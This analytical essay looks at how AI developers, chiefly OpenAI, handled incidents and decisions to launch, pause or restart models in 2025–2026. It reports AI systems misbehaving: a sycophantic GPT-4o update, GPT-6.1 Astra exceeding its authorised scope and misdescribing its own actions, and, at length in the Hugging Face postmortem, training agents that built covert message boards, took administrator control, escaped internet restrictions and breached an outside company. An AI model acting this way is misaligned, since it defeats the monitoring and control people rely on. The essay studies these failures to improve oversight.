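At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the prompt for the replies its chatbot, Grok, posts on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised, that it told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review. xAI did not name the employee or explain how they got around the review. The replies were public, but xAI is the only source for its explanation of them.

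Users had found a similar change in February, an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. After the May incident, the company promised extra checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

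Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had brought old instructions back into use. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could be extremist too. The update was active for 16 hours.

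xAI's explanation did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. If nobody had, the promised rule was either too narrow or not enforced. A rule about edits to the prompt may not cover a change elsewhere in the software that alters which prompt the model receives. It would be better to define the rule by its effect, so that any change to what the model is told needs a second person's approval.

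If anyone reviewed the update, they approved it. This is quite possible, because a reviewer can confirm that a few lines of code do what the author intended without learning how a model will respond to thousands of hostile posts. Reviewers may also share the author's intentions. Days before the July incident, xAI had openly added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed the line after the antisemitic posts. Running the altered bot on a sample of inflammatory posts would have tested its behavior directly.

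Mandatory review may still be useful despite the July failure. It might have stopped the February and May edits, each of which xAI attributed to one person acting alone, and nobody outside the company knows how many bad changes it has stopped since. But requiring a second person's approval mainly prevents people from acting alone, and does little to stop a change that both people think is fine. The July failure also lasted 16 hours, which suggests that the monitoring team either noticed it late or could not switch the bot off quickly.

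### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI regularly adjusts the models in ChatGPT between major releases. It rolled out one such update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened in more detail than companies usually give.

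OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make different kinds of response more or less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Staff had tested these changes separately, and each seemed beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

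Before launch, the updated model generally looked good in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

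OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of these impressions alone. OpenAI launched the update, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

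By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The account is OpenAI's own, but the main facts are probably right, because a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. It leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and how long anyone discussed them, so outsiders can't tell whether a deadline played any part. The testers had noticed a problem they could not name, and it is unclear whether they ever discussed it with the OpenAI researchers who studied that kind of problem. An hour's conversation might have made their objection much more specific.

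### Why a vague objection loses to a number

When a tester says that a model feels off, the manager can't tell what the engineers should fix or when the tester would be satisfied. The A/B result has a size and a direction, and the manager can compare it with results from earlier updates. It is also easier to defend afterwards, because a manager who launched after good results can show the chart if something goes wrong. A manager who delays a popular update because of a colleague's feeling may never be able to show that the delay was necessary. The engineers at Thiokol had the same difficulty as the tester on the night before the Challenger launch, when they could not support their worry about the cold with a convincing measurement.

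The A/B test result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and the test measured that same approval, which flattery increases. The good result showed that the training had worked as designed, but it could not show whether people were better off with a model that agreed with them.

A rough calculation shows that a good A/B result can outweigh testers' unease about some faults but not others. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that 90% of sound updates do well in an A/B test. If the possible fault is one that users dislike, such as slow or confused answers, perhaps only 20% of faulty updates do well, and a good result lowers the probability of a fault to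 about 7%. If the possible fault is flattery, perhaps 95% of faulty updates do well, and a good result raises the probability slightly, to about 26%.

These percentages are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A test can answer an objection only if the result would probably have been different had the objection been correct. Before setting aside the testers' unease, someone at OpenAI should have asked whether users would have disliked the model if the testers were right. Asking that takes a minute, and the answer would have been "not necessarily". An average over many users can also hide serious harm to a few, such as someone in a mental health crisis whose chatbot agrees with them enthusiastically.

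### When the number should win

Testers' instincts should not always stop a launch. OpenAI's post describes one occasion when those instincts proved right, but it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that later caused no trouble. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year, and people who know a model well may dislike almost any change in its style. If testers had a veto, a handful of employees could impose their taste on everyone who uses ChatGPT.

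Research on prediction also generally favours numbers over expert judgement. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts clearly did better in only a small minority of the studies. But these studies had an agreed outcome to predict, such as a diagnosis. A thumbs-up is only a stand-in for what OpenAI wanted to know, so a formula could predict it very accurately and still be no help.

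A company should usually trust a numerical result over an objection when the result measures what the objection is about. If a tester thinks that a model has become worse at arithmetic and a large, well-designed arithmetic test shows no decline, the company should believe the test. It can also reasonably give numbers more weight when a mistake is easy to reverse. OpenAI restored its old model within about five days of starting the rollout, and real use revealed a problem that its tests had missed. For an ordinary change of style, launching and watching closely may well be better than arguing for another week. That is a worse plan for a chatbot that many people rely on for personal advice, since restoring the old version does not undo decisions that the new one encouraged people to make.

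OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including problems with personality and deception, and to do so because of testers' impressions even when an A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. The company later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour.

The promise does not specify how strong an impression has to be or who judges it. If any doubt can block a launch, managers will soon start explaining doubts away. Requiring certainty would leave little changed since April 2025. One workable compromise would be to let a worried tester postpone the launch for two days and investigate with a colleague from the relevant research team. The tester would have to produce conversations that show the problem, or at least a test that could detect it. If the tester found nothing,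 the update would launch based on its quantitative results.

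## Decisions to withhold, pause and restart

In September 2026 OpenAI again had to weigh a model's strengths against staff concerns about its behaviour. This time the staff had test results, and the company withheld the model. OpenAI also paused training several times that year. These decisions were cautious, but outsiders know little about how the company made them.

### How OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

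OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. The model could finish difficult tasks with less human help than earlier ones, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. CBS News reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

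Mint reported that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also described its own actions inaccurately. It did worse on these measures than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier.

Each of these faults makes the other more serious. When a model oversteps its instructions, the user can undo the damage and set a tighter limit if the model reports honestly, but may never learn of the damage if the report is false.

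Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. A model that keeps working after an error message may also keep working when it lacks permission. By reducing laziness, OpenAI had therefore probably made the model more likely to exceed its scope, though a test that counted only completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

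News reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or only delayed it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". That sounds more like a delay, although customers may eventually receive a successor under another name.

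### Who was asked, and why then

Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Nobody has said publicly how many researchers objected or whether anyone argued for releasing the model. It is also unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, whether outside testers saw the model, and whether Altman or someone he had designated made the decision. Jain announced and explained the decision but may not have made it.

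It is also unclear whether the model missed a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand. If it did, employees can expect the same decision about the next model with similar scores. If leaders instead judged the results bad enough only after seeing them, the next decision may depend on who takes part and how badly the company needs a launch.

The timing is a reason for scepticism, because a company under this much pressure benefits from showing that it can restrain itself without being forced. Altman was due to open OpenAI's developer conference on Tuesday, the day after the announcement, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump that day. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for later that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

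OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had just launched GPT-6 Astra and then, the week before the announcement, two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It therefore had other new products to show developers.

But the announcement was odd publicity, because developers learned from it, on the eve of an event meant to win them over, that OpenAI's newest model misled its users. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI could probably have let October pass without explaining itself. Most likely, the test results gave OpenAI a real reason to wait, and the circumstances made waiting easier. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without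 seeing the results.

### The pauses of 2026

A developer that withholds a finished model soon loses sales. Pausing training delays later models, and customers may not notice for months. OpenAI used several kinds of pause in 2026, some at the same time.

| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | Length | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | Failures that its earlier tests had not caught | Over by 20 July | Built new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control |
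| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face breach in July | Varied; some runs were still waiting in late August | Checked each workload separately |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Strengthened research systems and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The breach and early evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | Set new safety and security requirements |
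| Astra work below a stricter security standard | Possible critical cyber capability, 7 August | Varied; much was still waiting on 18 August | Moved each workload to a more secure environment |
| Training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions, 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Attacked its own defences with AI agents and repaired the faults they found |

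OpenAI made these decisions itself. Its posts from August and early September, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), always refer to the decision-maker as "we". According to Shepparton News, the company did not answer questions about when the two-week pause had begun, so outsiders can't check how soon after the breach it stopped this training.

OpenAI's August pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", as quoted by the technology site tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Her criticism is fair with regard to verification, but the pauses were probably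 more than publicity, since OpenAI restricted its own research for weeks and reported considerable costs and delays.

The earliest pause in the table had the clearest conditions for resuming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests before the company restored limited access. Someone who doubts that the problem is solved can rerun those tests. OpenAI's condition for its largest run in August, a promise to establish "more evidence of alignment", is much harder to check.

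Anthropic at first took a different public position, insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet that summer it halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its training environments. Its statement and its actions are compatible if Anthropic meant only its overall pace, but they show that a company's public stance on slowing down is a poor guide to which activities it has stopped.

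Anthropic has also delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company told TechCrunch it made this decision independently of any security incident.

### Why restarting is a separate decision

An engineer can stop a run with only a good reason to worry, but whoever restarts it needs grounds for believing that the danger has passed or is small enough to accept. This is harder to establish, because a search that finds no more faults may have been too short. The two decisions also usually involve different people. On-call staff can stop a run at night, while a restart involves managers with a schedule to keep and engineers who have spent weeks on repairs and want them to be sufficient.

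OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both rules are necessary, because an engineer's power to stop a run may cause only a short delay if the manager who wants the results can approve the restart alone.

In principle, a pause should continue for as long as another day of work prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. To take invented numbers, suppose another breakout would be as bad as 1,000 days of delay, and ten days of repairs would cut its probability from 4% to 2%. Those repairs would prevent expected harm equal to 20 days of delay, so the company should extend the pause. Once ten more days would only cut the probability from 1% to 0.5%, they would prevent harm equal to five days of delay, and the company should restart. Nobody can know the right length of a pause when it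 begins, because it depends on what the engineers find.

Each extra day of delay leaves computers idle and researchers waiting, which is much easier to see than the harm the delay might prevent. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", but that he still expected to release new models soon.

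OpenAI restarted much of its research piece by piece that summer, which let it resume lower-risk work early. It prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the new environments. But a series of small approvals may never require anyone to judge the overall risk, and the company can gradually return to its old level of exposure through runs that each look acceptable.

OpenAI's largest run was still on hold on 26 August, when the company published its account of the breach. According to OpenAI, it restarted the run two days later, once the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The company has not published the evidence that persuaded it to restart the largest run.

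On 20 September, 23 days after the August restart, an agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run. The summer's repairs had evidently missed at least one way out. Monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour quickly, so the incident does not prove that the restart was a mistake. But staff took hours to stop the run, which shows that OpenAI had not adequately tested what would happen after an alert.

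OpenAI then said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped in several ways, including by reaching the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It also cut the training environment off from the live internet.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after the September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The word "trivially" weakens this reassurance, because an agent that reached the internet with difficulty but unnoticed would still be a serious problem, and the agents in these incidents were persistent.

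The 11 days appear to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The wider pause may have been shorter, since the company did not announce it until 25 September.

OpenAI announced this pause within five days of the incident but took 22 days to announce the restart, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had a good reason to keep the technical findings private at first, because some of the flaws were in software that other organisations also use. But it could have announced the restart date without describing the findings. Outsiders could not ask questions about the restart until the models had been training for three weeks.

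Outside checking was limited as well. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, and published this finding the day before OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. Before a restart, a developer could let an outside team try to break the repaired system, because that team would have no stake in ending the pause. This might add days to the pause.

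### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, two days before the restart, OpenAI published proposals for making reinforcement learning safer. Some are technical, such as checking training tasks by hand and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The most ambitious is to use safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already required before some releases.

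Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. Safety cases can cover more than releases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers are expected to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy.

A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. This might rest on smaller claims, such as that the model rarely attempts forbidden actions, that its environment contains the attempts it does make, and that monitoring catches the rest in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results, and a statement of the conditions under which it would no longer hold. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim instead of raising a general worry about the run.

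The September incident shows how a safety case could help. The claim that agents could not reach the internet was false because of a configuration error. The claim that monitoring would notice an escape was true, but the claim that an alert would quickly stop the run was false, which staff could have discovered beforehand by staging an alert. A checklist might also have included that exercise, but a safety case makes it easier to see that the whole argument depends on its result.

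OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and said it was still writing a framework for these practices. It also acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. One difficulty is that a model changes throughout training, so last week's test applies to a slightly different system, whereas engineers can test an aircraft part and then make thousands of copies. A safety case for training would therefore need an expiry date, or a limit on how much the model may improve before staff must retest it.

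The September proposals covered only reinforcement learning, not employees' or customers' use of models, and did not make an approved safety case a condition for the October restart. By 18 November, OpenAI had made a firmer commitment, writing that it had introduced safety cases along with its safety reviews between stages. But the Safety Advisory Group does not have to see the conclusions of those reviews, so the company could write a careful safety case that nobody independent reads.

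An unconvincing safety case should also be grounds for stopping a run. OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop work when proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". The pledge adds little unless someone other than the run's managers can reject their safety case.

Competition makes pausing harder. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring all leading developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor their models.

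OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because these come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. It addresses the right problem, but if outsiders cannot check whether a threshold has been reached, each developer would decide for itself when it applies.

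### Why some launches went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, 25 days later. The simplest explanation is that only the first passed the company's tests. In one test before the release, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra later did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope.

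Outside tests were less favourable to the model that OpenAI released. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but whether a model has "failed" depends partly on whose tests a company counts.

The availability of a substitute could also explain the different decisions. Without GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best product would have been one of the older GPT-5.6 models, whereas without GPT-6.1 Astra it could still sell a model less than a month old. But in April 2025, OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' unease, even though it could have kept the existing version. Having a substitute is therefore not enough by itself to make OpenAI withhold a release.

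By late September, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had both called for slower development, which may have made OpenAI less afraid of falling behind. But Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, and when OpenAI slowed its work in August, Anthropic was still saying it had no need to do the same.

Public scrutiny was intense throughout the period after the Hugging Face breach in July, but it did not prevent releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week after the incident of 20 September, while its most advanced training was on hold. Scrutiny may have affected decisions indirectly, by leading the company to test for behaviour it had previously overlooked. OpenAI designed its hacking test in response to the breach. If public pressure leads to a new test and that test leads to a delay, both contributed to the delay.

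The four explanations cannot be told apart from these cases because several conditions changed at once. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the model had failed a test, the company had a recent substitute, the public was watching closely and a rival was calling for restraint. Each of these four conditions can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and the public record covers only a few. The most informative case would be a model that failed a test when nobody outside was watching and the company had nothing else to sell, but outsiders are unlikely to hear about such a case.

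Better records could help show whether a developer's pass marks decide which models it releases. The developer could give its pass marks to an outside assessor before testing begins, then publish the results for every model, including those it withholds. Outsiders could then compare models that narrowly passed with models that narrowly failed. If the company released both kinds whenever it needed a new product, the pass marks did not decide the launches.

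## How OpenAI's staff handled the early signs of the Hugging Face breach

Several of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach, but some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the breach. After an alert on 27 June, they let a hacking test continue. In July the company restarted such tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI has published the dates of these decisions but not the names of the people who made them.

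### The decisions from May to July

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models in isolated computer environments. The agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of these training runs.

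The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff knew | What they decided | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No decision on record | Leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and found the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Leaders of incident response |
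| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of Artifactory | Took the service offline, repaired it and rebuilt it | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the board |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Resumed the hacking tests | OpenAI does not say who approved this or what they knew |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the breach of Hugging Face, then under way | None | Everyone at OpenAI, as far as is known |
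| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Nobody had connected the attack with OpenAI's agents |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to another hacking test, then to Hugging Face's credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, almost by accident. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some because its attacker had used them, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI staff.

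News reports sometimes make the staff's knowledge in May sound more complete than it may have been. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI says more narrowly that a team saw "instances of disallowed internet access", and the team may not have known how the agents were getting out. The headline also goes beyond OpenAI's concession that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

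### The advice of 27 June

The alert on 27 June concerned unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. "Advised" suggests that somebody else could have decided differently, but OpenAI mentions nobody who considered the advice.

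Time pressure does not explain this decision well. The responders had time to investigate and reach a largely correct conclusion about what the agents were doing, and OpenAI mentions no deadline that stopping the test would have put at risk. But the alert came on a Saturday, so fewer colleagues may have been available to consult, although OpenAI has not said so.

Unclear authority is a better explanation. In August, OpenAI promised rules on who may pause an activity and what staff must report, so those rules were presumably missing or vague in June. Without clear rules, on-call engineers who stopped a colleague's test would have had to justify the interruption themselves, but they could let it run without doing anything more.

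The nature of the test probably mattered too. Security staff normally treat a break-in as a reason to act, but ExploitGym is supposed to produce break-ins. Once the responders knew where the activity came from, they may have thought that explained it. That would have been a mistake, because the agents were supposed to attack only the software in their assigned tasks, not the service that supplied their packages.

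OpenAI's staff reacted differently to the alert of 19 July. About five and a half hours after it, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, before anyone had linked the activity to Hugging Face. By then they had dealt with one takeover of Artifactory, and the agents were penetrating OpenAI's own systems. The company could therefore stop these tests without proof that an outsider had been harmed. The agents read 956 stored secrets between the alert and the first stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and the event table in OpenAI's report.

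### What the responders could have known

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. On 27 June nobody could have known that agents would break into Hugging Face two weeks later, but the on-call staff had some evidence of trouble and could have found more with a little work.

The responders had already found that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. They could recognize this as evidence that the isolation had failed only if they knew the agents were supposed to be isolated. They may not have known, since OpenAI lets agents work together in some of its training and tests. They could have found out by asking the researchers who ran the test.

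Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, the day before the alert, and had created administrator accounts for themselves. Responders discovered an unauthorised account on 5 July while investigating the outage. A check of the service's administrators on 27 June would probably have revealed the same problem eight days earlier. OpenAI does not say whether anybody made such a check.

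The agents' written reasoning was another source of evidence. In a line from 26 June that OpenAI has published, an agent remarks excitedly that it seems to have administrator rights. Anyone who read that line would have realized something was wrong, but it would have been hard to find that day. METR and Redwood Research later used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days to study about 1,300 transcripts from July, according to their report. An engineer on weekend duty could check a list of accounts much more easily than read transcripts on that scale.

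Whether the advice was reasonable also depends on how often similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published that number. Suppose one in 200 alerts from hacking tests was a sign of serious trouble, and stopping a test was worthwhile if the chance of serious trouble exceeded 1%. An ordinary alert, at 0.5%, would not have justified a stop. If responders then found agents communicating across separate tasks, and this was ten times as common in serious cases as in harmless ones, the chance would rise to almost 5% and they should stop the test. If it was only twice as common, the chance would be about 1% and the decision could go either way.

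These figures are invented, but they illustrate which count would be useful. To help readers judge the advice of 27 June, OpenAI would have to report how many alerts led responders to find agents communicating without permission or using an internal service to move through the network, and how many of those alerts turned out to be harmless. The number of harmless alerts of all kinds is little help, because most may not have involved such findings.

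Even that count could be misleading. Until the investigation in late July, the 27 June alert would have been counted as harmless, because responders had examined it and knew of nothing terrible that had followed. If other alerts were also wrongly counted as harmless, past experience made the tests look safer than they were.

The on-call staff are therefore easier to fault for not telling others than for not stopping the test. Letting the test run may have been defensible, depending on those missing numbers. Telling the head of incident response that supposedly isolated agents had built a message board would have taken one message, and was worth doing even if the chance of trouble was very small. OpenAI does not say that anyone sent such a message.

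### Why the leaders did not know

By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, one about 40 days earlier and the other eight days earlier. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware that the board existed and of the significance of the agents' communication.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed this on X in August. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," he wrote, adding that the investigators' theory at the time was very different from what the company now knew. When a reporter asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the board had not told Stuckey and other leaders, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. No published account says why the employees did not tell them, so any explanation is an inference.

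Deadline pressure doesn't explain why nobody sent a message for 40 days, though it could explain forgetting for an afternoon. The team that saw the board in May had time to write it up, discuss it and ask who else should know. The responders on 27 June may have rushed on to the next alert, but they too had a week before the service failed.

The team may not have recognised the board as a security problem. AI researchers often see models earn a good score by doing something other than the intended task, which they call reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as a constant problem and reports that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who saw an agent asking others for a missing file could easily have treated it as another case of reward hacking and repaired the task. A security engineer would more likely have asked what else the agents could reach. OpenAI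 acknowledges that recognising such behaviour can require people from several specialist teams.

The facts were scattered across three groups, much as they are in a hidden profile. The May team knew that agents had reached the internet, the June responders knew that agents were moving through the network during a hacking test, and the July responders knew that somebody had taken over the service. Together, these facts suggested that the models themselves had learned to break out. The comparison with the experiments is imperfect because the three groups apparently had no meeting where they could have pooled what they knew.

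It is also possible that the June responders mentioned the board in an incident record, but the leaders never opened it or read it without seeing why it mattered. A duty to notify a named person helps when nobody sends the message, but if readers misunderstand the message, it needs to include an explanation from someone who knows how the models behave.

The employees' silence is harder to excuse if they knew in June that the models' behaviour was part of a pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told the METR and Redwood investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) describes another episode in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used a German website as a board. But the researchers spoke to the investigators in late July and August, after OpenAI had searched its old records,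 and they may have been describing what that search found.

This failure probably did more damage than the advice to let the test run. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests on 5 July, but the breach still began six days later. Stopping them on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either, if staff had then repaired the software and restarted the tests without asking what the models had learned.

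Acting on the observation in May could have changed more. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. This model apparently later led the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. The company had 16 days between the observation and the start of training to close the board. The model might have learned such behaviour anyway, since agents found several ways to communicate, but it would have had less opportunity.

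IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the response, which is a fair reading of June and July. The problem in May, however, was that nobody had treated the agents' behaviour as an incident, so improving the incident team would not have been enough.

### The restart of 7 July

Agents overloaded Artifactory late on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. The next day, responders investigating the outage found signs of an administrator-level takeover and opened a security incident. About five and a half hours later, a rebuilt version of the service was online. The team blocked the known route to administrator access, revoked credentials that the agents had shared, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

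The responders repaired the service quickly and competently, but their explanation of the incident was too narrow. They had treated a software flaw as the cause, so fixing it seemed reason enough to restart. They did not know that models trained in the old environment had already learned to look for ways around their restrictions. Agents reached the internet again by a different route within about a day of the restart, and had a new message board by 8 July.

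Rebuilding the service also cleared the old board. OpenAI calls this a side effect, but Willison's timeline lists deleting the messages among the company's repairs. The difference matters because deliberate deletion would mean that staff knew the messages existed. OpenAI's version is closer to first hand and fits Stuckey's statement. However, the responders had preserved the old service's storage, so they could presumably have read the messages before restarting the tests if they had known what to look for.

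The number of agents made a narrow repair especially risky. According to METR and Redwood, the new ExploitGym experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 10,000 would find a new way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. Once agents can communicate, the others can copy the one that succeeds. The true rate is unknown, but staff restarting a test on this scale needed evidence that even very rare behaviour was under control, and repairing one flaw could not provide it.

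A trial with a few hundred agents, watched closely for a day or two, would have been an easy precaution. With fewer agents likely to find the new route, the trial might have missed it, but reading what the agents wrote might still have shown that they were trying to get out. Instead, OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, while earlier ones were already using the new board. Nobody has said whether staff approved these launches individually or whether they followed automatically from the restart.

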